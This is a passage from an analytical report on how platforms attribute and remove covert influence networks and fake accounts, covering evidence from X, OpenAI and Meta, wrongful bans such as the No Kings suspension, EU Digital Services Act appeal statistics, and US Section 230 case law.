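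Several kinds of operator could leave the same technical traces. A government department could run the farm itself or hire a contractor. A commercial seller could create accounts in bulk and rent them to anyone, including customers outside China. Only about one account in a thousand posted on data centers, which could fit either a business with many customers or a state operation trying out a new subject. X's figures aren't enough to tell which kind of operator was responsible.

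Twitter, as X was then called, gave more evidence for a similar claim in August 2019. It suspended a spam network of about 200,000 accounts and published data on 936 others that had targeted the Hong Kong protests, according to Zhang. Twitter said it had "reliable evidence" of state backing and described some of it. China blocks Twitter, so users there normally need a VPN, but some of the 936 accounts had connected from specific unblocked IP addresses in mainland China. Ordinary spammers are unlikely to have such access, so these connections are some evidence of government involvement as well as location.

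In *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026), OpenAI went further than X on a campaign about the same subject. It said it had banned accounts that "likely originated in China", whose users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and asked for posts by supposed Americans. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the content to an unnamed Chinese technology company that holds several contracts with regional governments. This identifies an employer but doesn't establish that a government ordered the campaign, since the company may also have private clients. OpenAI's finding makes X's claim more plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that the two companies caught the same operators.

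The accounts also amplified genuine material. X identified an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site, as one they had shared. Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes the site's publisher, who denied any relationship with the accounts. An investigator who assumed that a network includes everyone whose work it promotes would have counted the Chronicle as part of it.

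X's owner, Elon Musk, also has an interest in this debate. As Axios pointed out, his AI businesses depend on data centers, and opposition to data centers is widespread even without foreign help. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area. These are good reasons to want the account names, though they don't make X's finding false.

### The same evidence at different companies

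Companies can be compared most fairly when they judge the same accounts. In 2023 Meta published lists of accounts on other services that it linked to covert networks it had removed from its own. By one count, Reddit later removed 95% of the accounts Meta had listed on its service, TikTok 62% and X 10%.

These percentages are only a rough guide. Without the number of accounts on each service, 95% could mean 19 out of 20. Operators may also have deleted some of the missing accounts themselves, and a count made a week after publication will differ from one made a year later.

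Even so, a gap between 95% and 10% is large enough to need an explanation. X may demand more proof, though its written rules generally require it to establish fewer facts than Meta's rules require of Meta, and Twitter's 2023 rules also banned networks of fake accounts. X may instead have investigated and found that Meta was wrong, but that would mean Meta was right about Reddit's accounts and wrong about nearly all of X's.

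A third explanation, that X didn't look closely or chose not to act, fits better. After buying the company in October 2022, Musk had dismissed much of the staff who did this work. The alternative would require extreme caution, since a company that left up an account it judged 90% likely to be fake would be treating one wrongful removal as more than nine times as bad as one missed fake.

A company shouldn't simply copy another's conclusion. OpenAI and Meta now send each other leads. OpenAI's tip led Meta to the Burke Institute network, and OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes banning China-linked accounts after a lead from Meta. A company that checks a lead against its own records adds new evidence, but if three companies remove accounts because of the same lead without checking it, they can all repeat one mistake.

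Reporters and researchers can add to a platform's evidence, as they did with the Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the institute. Fortune (2026) then found that the institute's site listed an author who hadn't known it was using her name, and experts who had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reported in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that at least three of its current or former experts were on the institute's roster and that none had heard of it.

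The institute said it was a legitimate think tank. These findings, which come from people with no access to OpenAI's or Meta's data, make that hard to believe. But the findings prove only that the institute misrepresented itself. The link to Russia still depends on what the two companies reported, and Meta's investigation began with OpenAI's information.

Publishers also responded differently to the same facts when OpenAI exposed seven invented journalists in October 2026. Middle East Monitor, a UK-based site, had run at least 21 articles by four of them, and it took down their author pages. Posts by another stayed up in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, although that section's rules forbid pretending to be someone else. These details come from NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

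### What an AI company can see

The invented journalists were part of an Iranian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The report also covers a Russian operation that ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

A social platform sees the finished post and the connection used to publish it, while an AI company can see people preparing the work and sometimes discussing their jobs. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior, describing their aims, their methods and the fake identity through which they apparently controlled the center. The Iranian operators used it to improve long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports.

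Records of what people asked a chatbot to do can prove things that a platform usually has to infer. Several fake accounts with similar posts suggest a common operator, while a report to a manager about those accounts comes close to an admission. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes one user who said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and others in the same operation who had ChatGPT draft performance reviews. The claim about an employer isn't conclusive, since people can lie in prompts, but performance reviews that match posts found elsewhere are stronger evidence.

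An AI company can also see people building tools to automate accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. That request would be strong evidence of automation for those platforms, which might otherwise see only accounts that log in at odd hours.

In most cases, however, OpenAI didn't see the Russian operators use its models to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the center published was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. A detector of machine-written text would have had nothing to find in such work, and the employees would have passed a check on whether they were real people.

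OpenAI could judge the Iranian operation's audience only from outside. It found that the operation's comments got few likes, views or replies, but nearly 100 of its articles had appeared in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI doesn't know how many people read them.

Internal reports can also mislead, because the people who write them want to impress someone. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". That warning applies to OpenAI's most striking example. The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event at a school, a Polish outlet picked up the story,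 and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded.

OpenAI gave the operation its highest rating so far, Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far an influence operation spreads. Press coverage confirms that an event happened and that a politician reacted. That coverage alone doesn't show that a Russian email caused the event, so this part of the case relies more on the operators' own account. The best confirmation would be a copy of the email from a school that received it.

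OpenAI was as cautious as Meta about who was responsible. In the Russian case it named no specific group, although it saw signs of a connection to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania. Reports have described that organisation as a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but it couldn't identify the firm or its client.

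Even an internal memo doesn't prove who ordered an operation if it never names the superior. Operators can also avoid leaving these records. Linvill told NPR that the Russians had used AI to save work and that this had helped get them caught. A more careful team could write its own memos or run a freely available model on its own computers.

### Outside checks

From October 2018, Twitter let outsiders examine much of what it had removed by publishing the posts of networks that it linked to states. In 2022 it moved to releasing such data through a group of approved researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of platform takedowns and other coordinated operations between 2019 and 2024, by DiResta's count. The extra evidence it gathered sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't.

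Twitter made its last big release on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company. It gave researchers posts from six inauthentic networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter had connected three of the networks to China and three to Iran. Within a week, the observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had published an analysis of the networks' behavior and the limits of Twitter's attribution. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333, or about 84%, had no likes, which showed that the operations had mostly failed. That didn't undermine the removals, since the accounts were fake whether or not anyone read them.

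Outside analysis could also embarrass the researchers' own government. In August 2022 the observatory and the research company Graphika used data from Twitter and Meta to describe covert accounts that promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the "presumptive" countries of origin, while Meta named only the United States. The analysts did not name an operator. Three months later Meta wrote that its investigation had found links to people associated with the US military, so the attribution became firmer after the accounts had been removed.

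Outsiders can be badly wrong too. The standard example is Hamilton 68, a dashboard launched in August 2017 by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund. It showed which topics were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance associated with Russian influence efforts. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret, and many journalists treated whatever appeared on the dashboard as the work of Russian bots.

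Twitter reconstructed the dashboard's list of accounts from the data the dashboard requested. Internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023 show that only 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia. Yoel Roth, who later ran the company's trust and safety team, objected that the dashboard was labelling genuine right-leaning users as Russian. Twitter never published its analysis, so the public kept reading the dashboard without knowing about the company's doubts.

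The Alliance answered that it had never claimed every account was a bot or under Russian control, and that journalists had misread the dashboard. It had deliberately included people who spread Russian themes of their own accord. This describes its method fairly but is a weak defence of a secret list, because readers couldn't tell which accounts were which. Twitter's figure isn't conclusive either, because a Russian operator can register an account outside Russia, so the other 608 weren't necessarily all genuine. But sharing the same stories as a Russian outlet is weak evidence of working for one, since people who agree with the stories share them too.

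If Twitter had published its analysis, or the Alliance had published its list, other researchers could have corrected the mistake within weeks. Much of the system that allowed such checks no longer exists. X ended the data releases and the free access to posts that many researchers had relied on. In 2024, the Stanford observatory wound down and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders track public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

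Part of the reason was political. Republican critics argued that research on influence operations had become a way for the government to have speech censored. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, described the department's former Global Engagement Center as "heavily involved" in censorship by proxy during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the project in question, replies that the center sent it 15 relevant tips, that the researchers passed on only nine, and that platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the project sent. Her reply counters the claim that the center dictated removals, though people can still reasonably dispute whether a government should send such tips at all. But publishing data on accounts that a platform has already removed on its own initiative is much less of a problem.

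Outsiders have some ways to check a takedown. Meta still publishes technical indicators from the covert networks it removes, such as web addresses, which other companies and researchers can search for elsewhere. Seven of the twelve networks in its August report also operated on other named services, including four on X, so someone could repeat the 2023 comparison. Outsiders can use these indicators to trace an operation, but they can't read the posts Meta has removed or test whether the accounts behaved as one group.

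## Wrongful removals and appeals

Outsiders can rarely check whether a platform was right to remove an account, but the account's owner knows whether it was genuine. Owners' complaints are therefore one of the few public signs of mistakes. Spammers can also claim to be innocent, so the clearest cases are those where the company admitted an error.

### X's errors in spring 2026

In mid-March 2026, X suspended large numbers of users for "inauthentic behaviors". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that many of them said they had only liked posts, reposted or scrolled as usual. Bier, X's head of product, said a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged a group of accounts for about 12 hours. He said X had reinstated 99% of those accounts by 14 March.

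The 99% figure is hard to interpret without a total. The remaining 1% would be 100 accounts if the bug hit 10,000, and 10,000 if it hit a million. The figure also covers only accounts that X traced to the bug. Users had been complaining for several days, not 12 hours, and one said that X had suspended an account with 249,000 followers more than four months earlier. Others received emails saying that X had restored their accounts when it hadn't.

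Wrongful removals caused by a software bug are the easiest to undo, because once engineers find the bug, they can restore every account it flagged without considering individual appeals.

The following month's errors had no such single cause. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) dated the start of a new wave of suspensions to around 3 April. On 9 April Bier wrote that X was identifying and suspending 208 bots a minute, or about 300,000 a day. If only 1% of those were genuine users, X was wrongly suspending about 3,000 people a day. Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) reports that X told the UK Parliament it had suspended about 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024, or about 1,500 a minute, so Bier was presumably counting only some kinds of account.

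WIRED's *X’s Big Bot Purge* found that X had suspended accounts run by people, many of whom used them to collect niche pornography in private. One man had never posted from his suspended second account, which he used to bookmark and like videos. X had not disclosed how many people it had wrongly suspended, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, a summary of WIRED's reporting.

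X's rules allow pseudonyms and up to ten accounts per person, so an anonymous second account is not a violation. But an account that likes hundreds of posts on one subject, writes nothing and has an anonymous owner behaves much like one run by a seller of fake likes. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an X anti-spam update in May seemed to be blocking the opposite kind of user, people who were very active. Bier expects AI to make bots increasingly hard to detect, according to Social Media Today. If he is right, X will have to block more real people by mistake, let more bots through or find better evidence.

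### Bans on Facebook and Instagram

In 2025 more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had banned them from Facebook or Instagram and that they couldn't appeal or speak to anyone, according to a BBC report carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline. Some feared the police would get involved, and others worried about their online businesses. Meta repeatedly refused to comment on the wider problem, but it frequently overturned bans when the BBC raised individual cases.

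Those reversals are good evidence that some of the bans were wrong. They can't show how many, because the BBC presumably raised its most persuasive cases, and Meta may have restored a few doubtful accounts to avoid bad publicity.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, heard similar stories when it asked for public comments on account bans. It received more than 750 that met its terms, according to its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Many people wrote that Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted anything like it. Others said that strangers had hacked and misused their accounts. Some opened a new account to get customer support through a Meta Verified subscription, then lost that account too, because Meta forbids banned users from opening another.

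### Two protests

A platform can also harm genuine users when it is right about the fake account. In July 2018, Facebook disabled a Washington protest event that a false Page had created, though the event also had five genuine co-hosts. Facebook could reasonably worry that a deceptive operator was steering people towards a street confrontation. But if its software allowed, it could have removed the false Page, left the event with the co-hosts, and added a note about who had created it. That would have ended the operator's control without cancelling anyone else's plans.

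Legum (2026) reported in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a genuine coalition that organises protests against President Trump, at about 1:30 p.m. on 17 October 2026. Thousands of the coalition's events were taking place that day. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but the group couldn't post until after 5 p.m.

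Meta apologised that evening and said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting could trigger its systems. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta then said instead that a tool from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

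If that explanation is correct, the software correctly detected a program reading Instagram but wrongly treated the account as a bot. Reading at machine speed doesn't show that a machine writes the posts, and No Kings wasn't misrepresenting who it was. Reading speed will also become weaker evidence as more people use AI agents to read for them.

The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. Meta's cross-check program lets it designate important civic groups so that a human reviews decisions about them before they take effect. The Board said it was unclear why No Kings wasn't included.

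Legum listed the suspension among a series of "errors" that had affected Trump's critics, including Albanian groups whose accounts Instagram disabled in September. Meta did not answer his question about whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. Legum's list is reason enough to ask, but it can't show bias without a comparable count of errors that affected Trump's supporters, which only Meta could produce.

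### Who pays for a mistake

In an invented example, a baker receives $3,000 of orders a month through Instagram, and Meta earns $20 a month from the advertisements it shows her. If Meta wrongly bans her for three months, she loses $9,000 in orders and Meta loses $60 in advertising income. Most of her followers will keep using Instagram, so Meta's income from them barely changes. She can't take those followers to a competitor, and she may also lose contacts and photographs.

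Wrongful bans also do some harm to the platform. It pays staff to handle complaints, and people who hear about the bans may trust it less or cancel a subscription. This harm is small when the victim is unknown, but much larger when the victim is a national protest movement or when a BBC reporter is covering the case, which may be why Meta corrected those errors faster.

The $9,000 does not appear in Meta's financial accounts. Under the cost formula, a company that counts only its own losses will therefore ban small users on too little evidence, even if it is too slow to remove scammers who buy advertising.

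Lost speech is the hardest harm to measure. Meta restored No Kings' account the same day, but the group had already lost the use of it for an afternoon when its supporters were on the streets and early voting was under way.

### Appealing in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act puts part of the burden of wrongful removals on platforms by giving users a right of appeal. A platform that restricts an account must tell the user, give its reasons and explain how to contest the decision.

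The user can then file a free internal complaint, and the platform reviews its own decision. Platforms must not rely on software alone for that review. Users of X and Meta have described rejections that arrived within seconds or moments, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule if they happened in the EU.

If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent out-of-court body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, lists nine certified bodies in eight countries. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin. The platform pays for the procedure, which is free for the user apart from a small fee at the Hungarian body. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the body's decision doesn't bind it. The user can also go to court.

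Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, for April 2025 to March 2026, describes how one of the larger bodies works. The user fills in a short form, and staff check that the case is within their scope. They ask the platform for the relevant material, such as the last post that led to a suspension, and judge whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, they can issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. The average case takes 65 days.

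The Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, so it couldn't help the users X suspended in the spring. It also doesn't take cases about impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it would have turned away many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board about Meta's bans.

### Reconciling the figures

The most quoted number comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested through their internal systems. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found a reversal rate of 39.1%. Out-of-court bodies report much higher figures, mainly because they count different things.

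| Source | Period | What it counts | Number | Went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | First two years of the law | Internal complaints | 165 million | 30% |
| Maynard | July to December 2025 | Internal complaints with a published outcome | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| European Commission | January to June 2025 | Out-of-court disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
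| Maynard | July to December 2025 | Out-of-court decisions about all very large services | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | All its decisions | More than 10,200 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions in which it saw the content | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | Account suspensions in which it saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

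The first two rows mix posts, advertisements, products and accounts. Online shops reverse a far larger share of decisions than social networks. SHEIN reversed 93.5%, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with consistency and completeness in the EU data of all eight social platforms they examined, so small differences between platforms mean little.

Neither of those totals gives a separate rate for account suspensions, but Meta's figures for account terminations in the EU in the first half of 2025, given earlier, allow a rough estimate. Meta received at most about 3.2 million appeals and restored about 557,000 accounts, so it granted at least 17% of appeals if every restoration followed one. The rate could be lower if Meta restored some accounts without an appeal.

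Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court appeals body, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year, of which 12,400 were eligible. More than 14,000 of the disputes received were about suspended accounts, but only a little over 5,000 of those were eligible. About 4,600 of the eligible suspension cases concerned Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them.

Appeals Centre Europe's first report, *Transparency Report* (2025), counted nearly 10,000 disputes from November 2024 to August 2025. This figure can't simply be added to the totals above because the two periods overlap by five months.

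The 88% in the table includes 7,378 default decisions, or 72% of the total. These defaults probably also explain most of the jump from the Commission's 52% to Maynard's 85.5%, since the Centre began accepting suspension cases in the middle of 2025. In User Rights cases where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user.

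Winning an appeal often doesn't change the platform's decision. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions.

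### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A platform's reversal rate, the share of appealed removals it overturns, can differ greatly from its error rate, the share of all removals that were wrong. Journalists and officials often cite the first as if it were the second. Suppose a platform removes a million accounts, of which 990,000 are fake and 10,000 are genuine, so its error rate is 1%. Half of the genuine users appeal, but the operators of only 1% of the fake accounts do. The platform therefore receives 5,000 genuine appeals and 9,900 false ones. If it judges them all correctly, its reversal rate is 34%.

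If the operators of the fake accounts appeal for 10% of their accounts, the platform receives 99,000 false appeals and its reversal rate drops to about 5%, even though it has made the same mistakes as before.

Appeal reviewers make mistakes too, upholding some wrongful removals and reversing some correct ones. A platform may also reverse a decision that was right at the time, for instance because a seller has since sent in a missing document. A rising reversal rate can result from more wrongful removals, a fairer appeals team or a change in who appeals.

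A default decision shows only that the platform did not send its material, which can happen whether the account belongs to a spammer or a legitimate user. Critics can fairly cite these decisions as evidence that Meta isn't cooperating, but not as evidence that it wrongly suspended thousands of people.

The 35% rate for reviewed suspensions is more informative, but it comes from a small, unrepresentative group of cases. Meta and TikTok controlled which cases the Centre could review. They may have found it easier to send material when a specific post had broken a specific rule, and those cases could well be their strongest.

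### Evidence the user can't see

The Centre's method suits suspensions that result from posts. It asks for the last piece of content that broke the rules, but a platform may remove a suspected fake account because of its registration data, devices or request speed, so there may be no offending post to send. Most of the eligible suspension disputes concerned alleged violations of account policies, which may be one reason so little material arrived. Some platforms sent the text of the user's profile instead, which the Centre found of little use. Others said they couldn't locate the content. Eder and colleagues note that some companies struggle to track their own decisions from start to finish, so secrecy isn't always the reason evidence is missing.

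Secrecy limits what users learn. In March, X's notices cited "aggressive and random repost and/or liking" or "indiscriminate following" without identifying the specific activity. The usual argument for such vagueness, and for Stack Exchange's private lists, is that operators of fake accounts would use the details to avoid detection.

The argument that disclosing evidence helps attackers evade detection is strong for exact thresholds but much weaker for the general kind of evidence. No Kings could dispute Meta's first explanation because it was specific enough to be shown false. In its second explanation, Meta told the public that sudden bursts of reading at four times the normal rate could lead to a suspension. Attackers can use that information by reading more slowly, but they then do less damage.

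Reviewers outside the company could see the rest of the evidence in confidence. Out-of-court bodies already receive posts that platforms have removed from public view. When the Oversight Board asked Meta about its systems for assessing accounts, Meta answered all its questions, and the Board left some details out of its published decision to protect a journalist. For a suspected fake account, a reviewer would need the signals that counted against it, when they occurred, how many other accounts were linked to it and the software's estimate of how likely it was to be fake.

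In a confidential review, the user can't rebut evidence that only the reviewer has read. The reviewer can partly make up for this by asking about innocent explanations, such as whether the user shares an office connection or has given an AI tool access to the account. The last question would probably have settled the No Kings case in minutes. Each additional copy of the evidence also increases the risk of a leak, so confidential review is practical for a few thousand out-of-court cases a year but not for 45 million internal complaints.

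### The Oversight Board's account cases

Until recently, Meta's Oversight Board reviewed only decisions about content. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) presented the Board's first review of a disabled account as a step towards more transparency at Meta. The Board could review that account only because Meta referred the case, and it still has no authority to hear ordinary users' appeals against bans.

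In this case, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. On 4 June 2026 the Board upheld the ban because of these threats. It also found that Meta had not reviewed them swiftly and had acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

The Board was much less satisfied with the way Meta disables accounts in general. Meta stated on one page that five strikes (recorded violations) could lead to a 30-day restriction on posting, and on another that ten could. It told the Board that its only penalty for an Instagram account before disabling it is to block live broadcasting, a feature available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Many users therefore face no effective penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. The Board suggested a read-only period,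 which X already uses. With that option available, Meta should also require stronger proof before a permanent ban, as the earlier comparison of milder measures showed.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations. Users should be able to see the reasons for a ban even after losing access, and to explain in writing why they think it was wrong. Platforms should disclose the role of automation and prioritise human review of borderline cases. The Board added that an appeal isn't effective if it sends the same inputs through the same automated process. It also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule. Meta says it has carried out an earlier recommendation on reporting account restrictions by including such figures in its EU transparency reports.

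On 2 December 2026, the Oversight Board announced another case about a disabled account. Meta had disabled an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and which had posted only a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. Meta referred the case because it can be difficult to determine a user's intent from information about their account, according to the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

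The new case is closer to the problem of suspected fakes, since reviewers often judge accounts that have posted almost nothing. But both cases depend on words and images that anyone can see, so neither addresses how much hidden technical evidence Meta needs before it calls an account inauthentic.

### Can AI-run accounts flood the appeals system?

An operator who uses a language model to write posts can also use it to write appeals, each with a different and plausible story. In the earlier example, if operators appealed for 10% of their fakes instead of 1%, the platform would have about 104,000 appeals to read instead of 14,900, and genuine users would wait longer. If reviewers wrongly accepted 2% of false appeals, they would restore 1,980 fake accounts instead of 198.

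An appeal would also become weaker evidence that an account is genuine. In the original example, 1% of removed accounts were genuine, compared with 34% of those that appealed. That gap would shrink once operators could appeal without effort or expense.

EU law lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" ones. Maynard counted about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them (92%), more than one for every five complaints it decided. The other services together imposed about 137,000, or roughly one for every 280 complaints.

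YouTube may have had an unusual amount of abuse, or it may be unusually quick to call complaints unfounded. Its 9.6% reversal rate is consistent with either explanation. The data don't show how many complaints came from software or fake accounts, so they aren't evidence that AI-run accounts are already flooding appeals. They do show that a platform can block complainants on a very large scale, and some of those blocked may be genuine users who kept complaining because nobody had listened.

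The number of disputes someone files is, on its own, a poor test of abuse. In March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around one football match. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and sided with Vigilia Tech in all 20.

A platform could ask people to pass a challenge before they appeal, and review accounts that share a device as one case. The challenge would need an alternative for people who can't complete it, or it would exclude some of the users that appeals are meant to protect.

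If platforms had to obey default decisions from out-of-court bodies, an operator could recover thousands of fake accounts by filing forms and waiting for the 30 days to pass. At present, a default win against Meta seldom restores an account, which protects Meta from this tactic but leaves genuine users without a remedy. Making default decisions binding would help those users, and platforms could protect themselves from fraudulent claims by sending their evidence on time.

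## Legal exposure for removing and for leaving up

The EU's out-of-court bodies can't force a platform to restore an account, but courts and regulators can make its mistakes expensive. In the cost formula, a user's right to sue raises the threshold by adding to the cost of a wrongful removal, while a fine for leaving an account up lowers it by adding to the cost of a miss. Countries differ greatly in how much their laws add to each cost.

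### Suits over removed accounts in the United States

Platforms face almost no legal risk in the United States for wrongly removing an account. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Judges regard taking such material down as a publisher's decision, so they dismiss most suits over it. Users can't invoke the First Amendment against a private company, because it restrains only the government, but the company can invoke it to defend its choices about what to carry.

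One of these suits concerned a suspected covert network. In 2018 Facebook removed 70 accounts that it believed the Internet Research Agency controlled, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Defeats Russian 'News' Agency's Censorship Claim*. The Federal Agency of News, a Russian company whose account was among them, sued for breach of contract, discrimination and violation of the First Amendment. Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the case in 2019, then dismissed it permanently in January 2020.

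The company made two arguments to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. It argued that Facebook became a creator of content by using data mining to steer users towards it. Koh followed earlier rulings that recommending content doesn't create it. The company also argued that Facebook had become a public forum, and Koh replied that a private company doesn't become one because many people post on its site. Goldman (2020), in *Facebook Still Isn’t Obligated to Publish Russian Troll Content*, thought both arguments hopeless and pointed out that well-meaning critics of the platforms often make them too. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, tracks such suits and generally sides with the platforms.

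Facebook never had to prove that the Russian news company suing it was connected to the Internet Research Agency. Section 230 protects a decision not to publish whether or not the suspicion behind it was correct, so the company would have lost even if Facebook had confused it with another Russian news site.

*Online Account Terminations/Content Removals* (Goldman and Miers, 2021) collects 62 American cases over removed accounts and content. The service won every case that reached a final outcome, and about 90% of the cases ended on a motion to dismiss or at a similarly early stage. More than half of the plaintiffs had no lawyer, which probably weakened their arguments, but those with lawyers did no better. Section 230 succeeded in fewer than half of the cases because companies also relied on the First Amendment and on their own terms of service. Goldman and Miers warn that their collection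 is incomplete, and Miers worked for Google at the time, but missing cases are unlikely to overturn a pattern this uniform. The wins aren't evidence that the removals were correct, since the courts seldom got far enough to examine that question.

A platform doesn't weaken its legal position by letting software alone decide which accounts to remove. Goldman's *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* describes the case of Jeremy Ryan, who lost seven accounts on X. Ryan argued that X had no Section 230 protection because its AI system had chosen the accounts. In 2024 the judge found no authority for denying a company that protection because it moderates with AI. The judge also held that X's terms, which allowed it to suspend anyone for any reason or none, were enough on their own to bar all of Ryan's claims.

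Another part of Section 230 does depend on a platform's motives, because it protects only good-faith removals of material the platform considers objectionable. In a March 2026 case, a livestreamer accused the service Tagged of disabling his account and keeping $10,000. Tagged relied on the good-faith provision, but the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground because it would first have to know why Tagged had disabled the account. The livestreamer lost anyway, partly because Tagged's terms reserved the right to close accounts. *Section 230’s Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More* (Goldman, 2026) advises defendants to rely on the publisher provision instead. A platform that does so usually doesn't have to explain its evidence to a judge.

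Florida and Texas tried to change this in 2021 by restricting how platforms moderate. Florida's law allowed damages of up to $100,000 for moderating inconsistently or for removing users without telling them. A company that wrongly suspended 1,000 Floridians without notice could have owed up to $100 million, which would have led it to require much more proof before removing accounts. A judge blocked Florida's law before it took effect.

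In July 2024, in Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings because neither court had considered the full range of situations the laws covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). A majority also wrote that the First Amendment protects platforms' moderation of content. Goldman (2024) expected a final answer on the two laws to take years.

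Platforms can't be sure that the majority's reasoning covers removing fake accounts. A company that removes hateful posts is choosing what kind of publication it wants to be, but removing an account because of its registration data is a decision about who runs it, whatever it posts. A platform could reply that authenticity is an editorial value, as X's head of product implied when he defended removing AI chatbot accounts.

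### What still makes removal risky

Contract claims are the most promising way around Section 230, because a user can argue that the platform broke a promise to them. On 28 April 2026, two judges in the same federal district in California disagreed about how far this argument works. Goldman's *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* covers both cases. In one, Instagram had closed six accounts belonging to the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate. The judge held that any promise of notice or appeal would be part of the decision not to publish, so Section 230 covered it. The Tates' lawyer also couldn't find such a promise in Instagram's terms.

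Meta suspended the accounts of a former candidate for the Georgia state senate, who sued. The judge held that sending notices and running an appeals process are not publishing, so Section 230 doesn't protect Meta from claims that it broke promises about them. The candidate still lost on other grounds.

Goldman prefers the first view, since notice and appeal only matter once a platform has decided to remove something. If the second view prevails, platforms will have a reason to promise as little as possible. Paying for an account makes no difference to Section 230. Goldman's *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* describes a case in which a judge rejected a paying user's contract claim because the statute has no exception for contracts.

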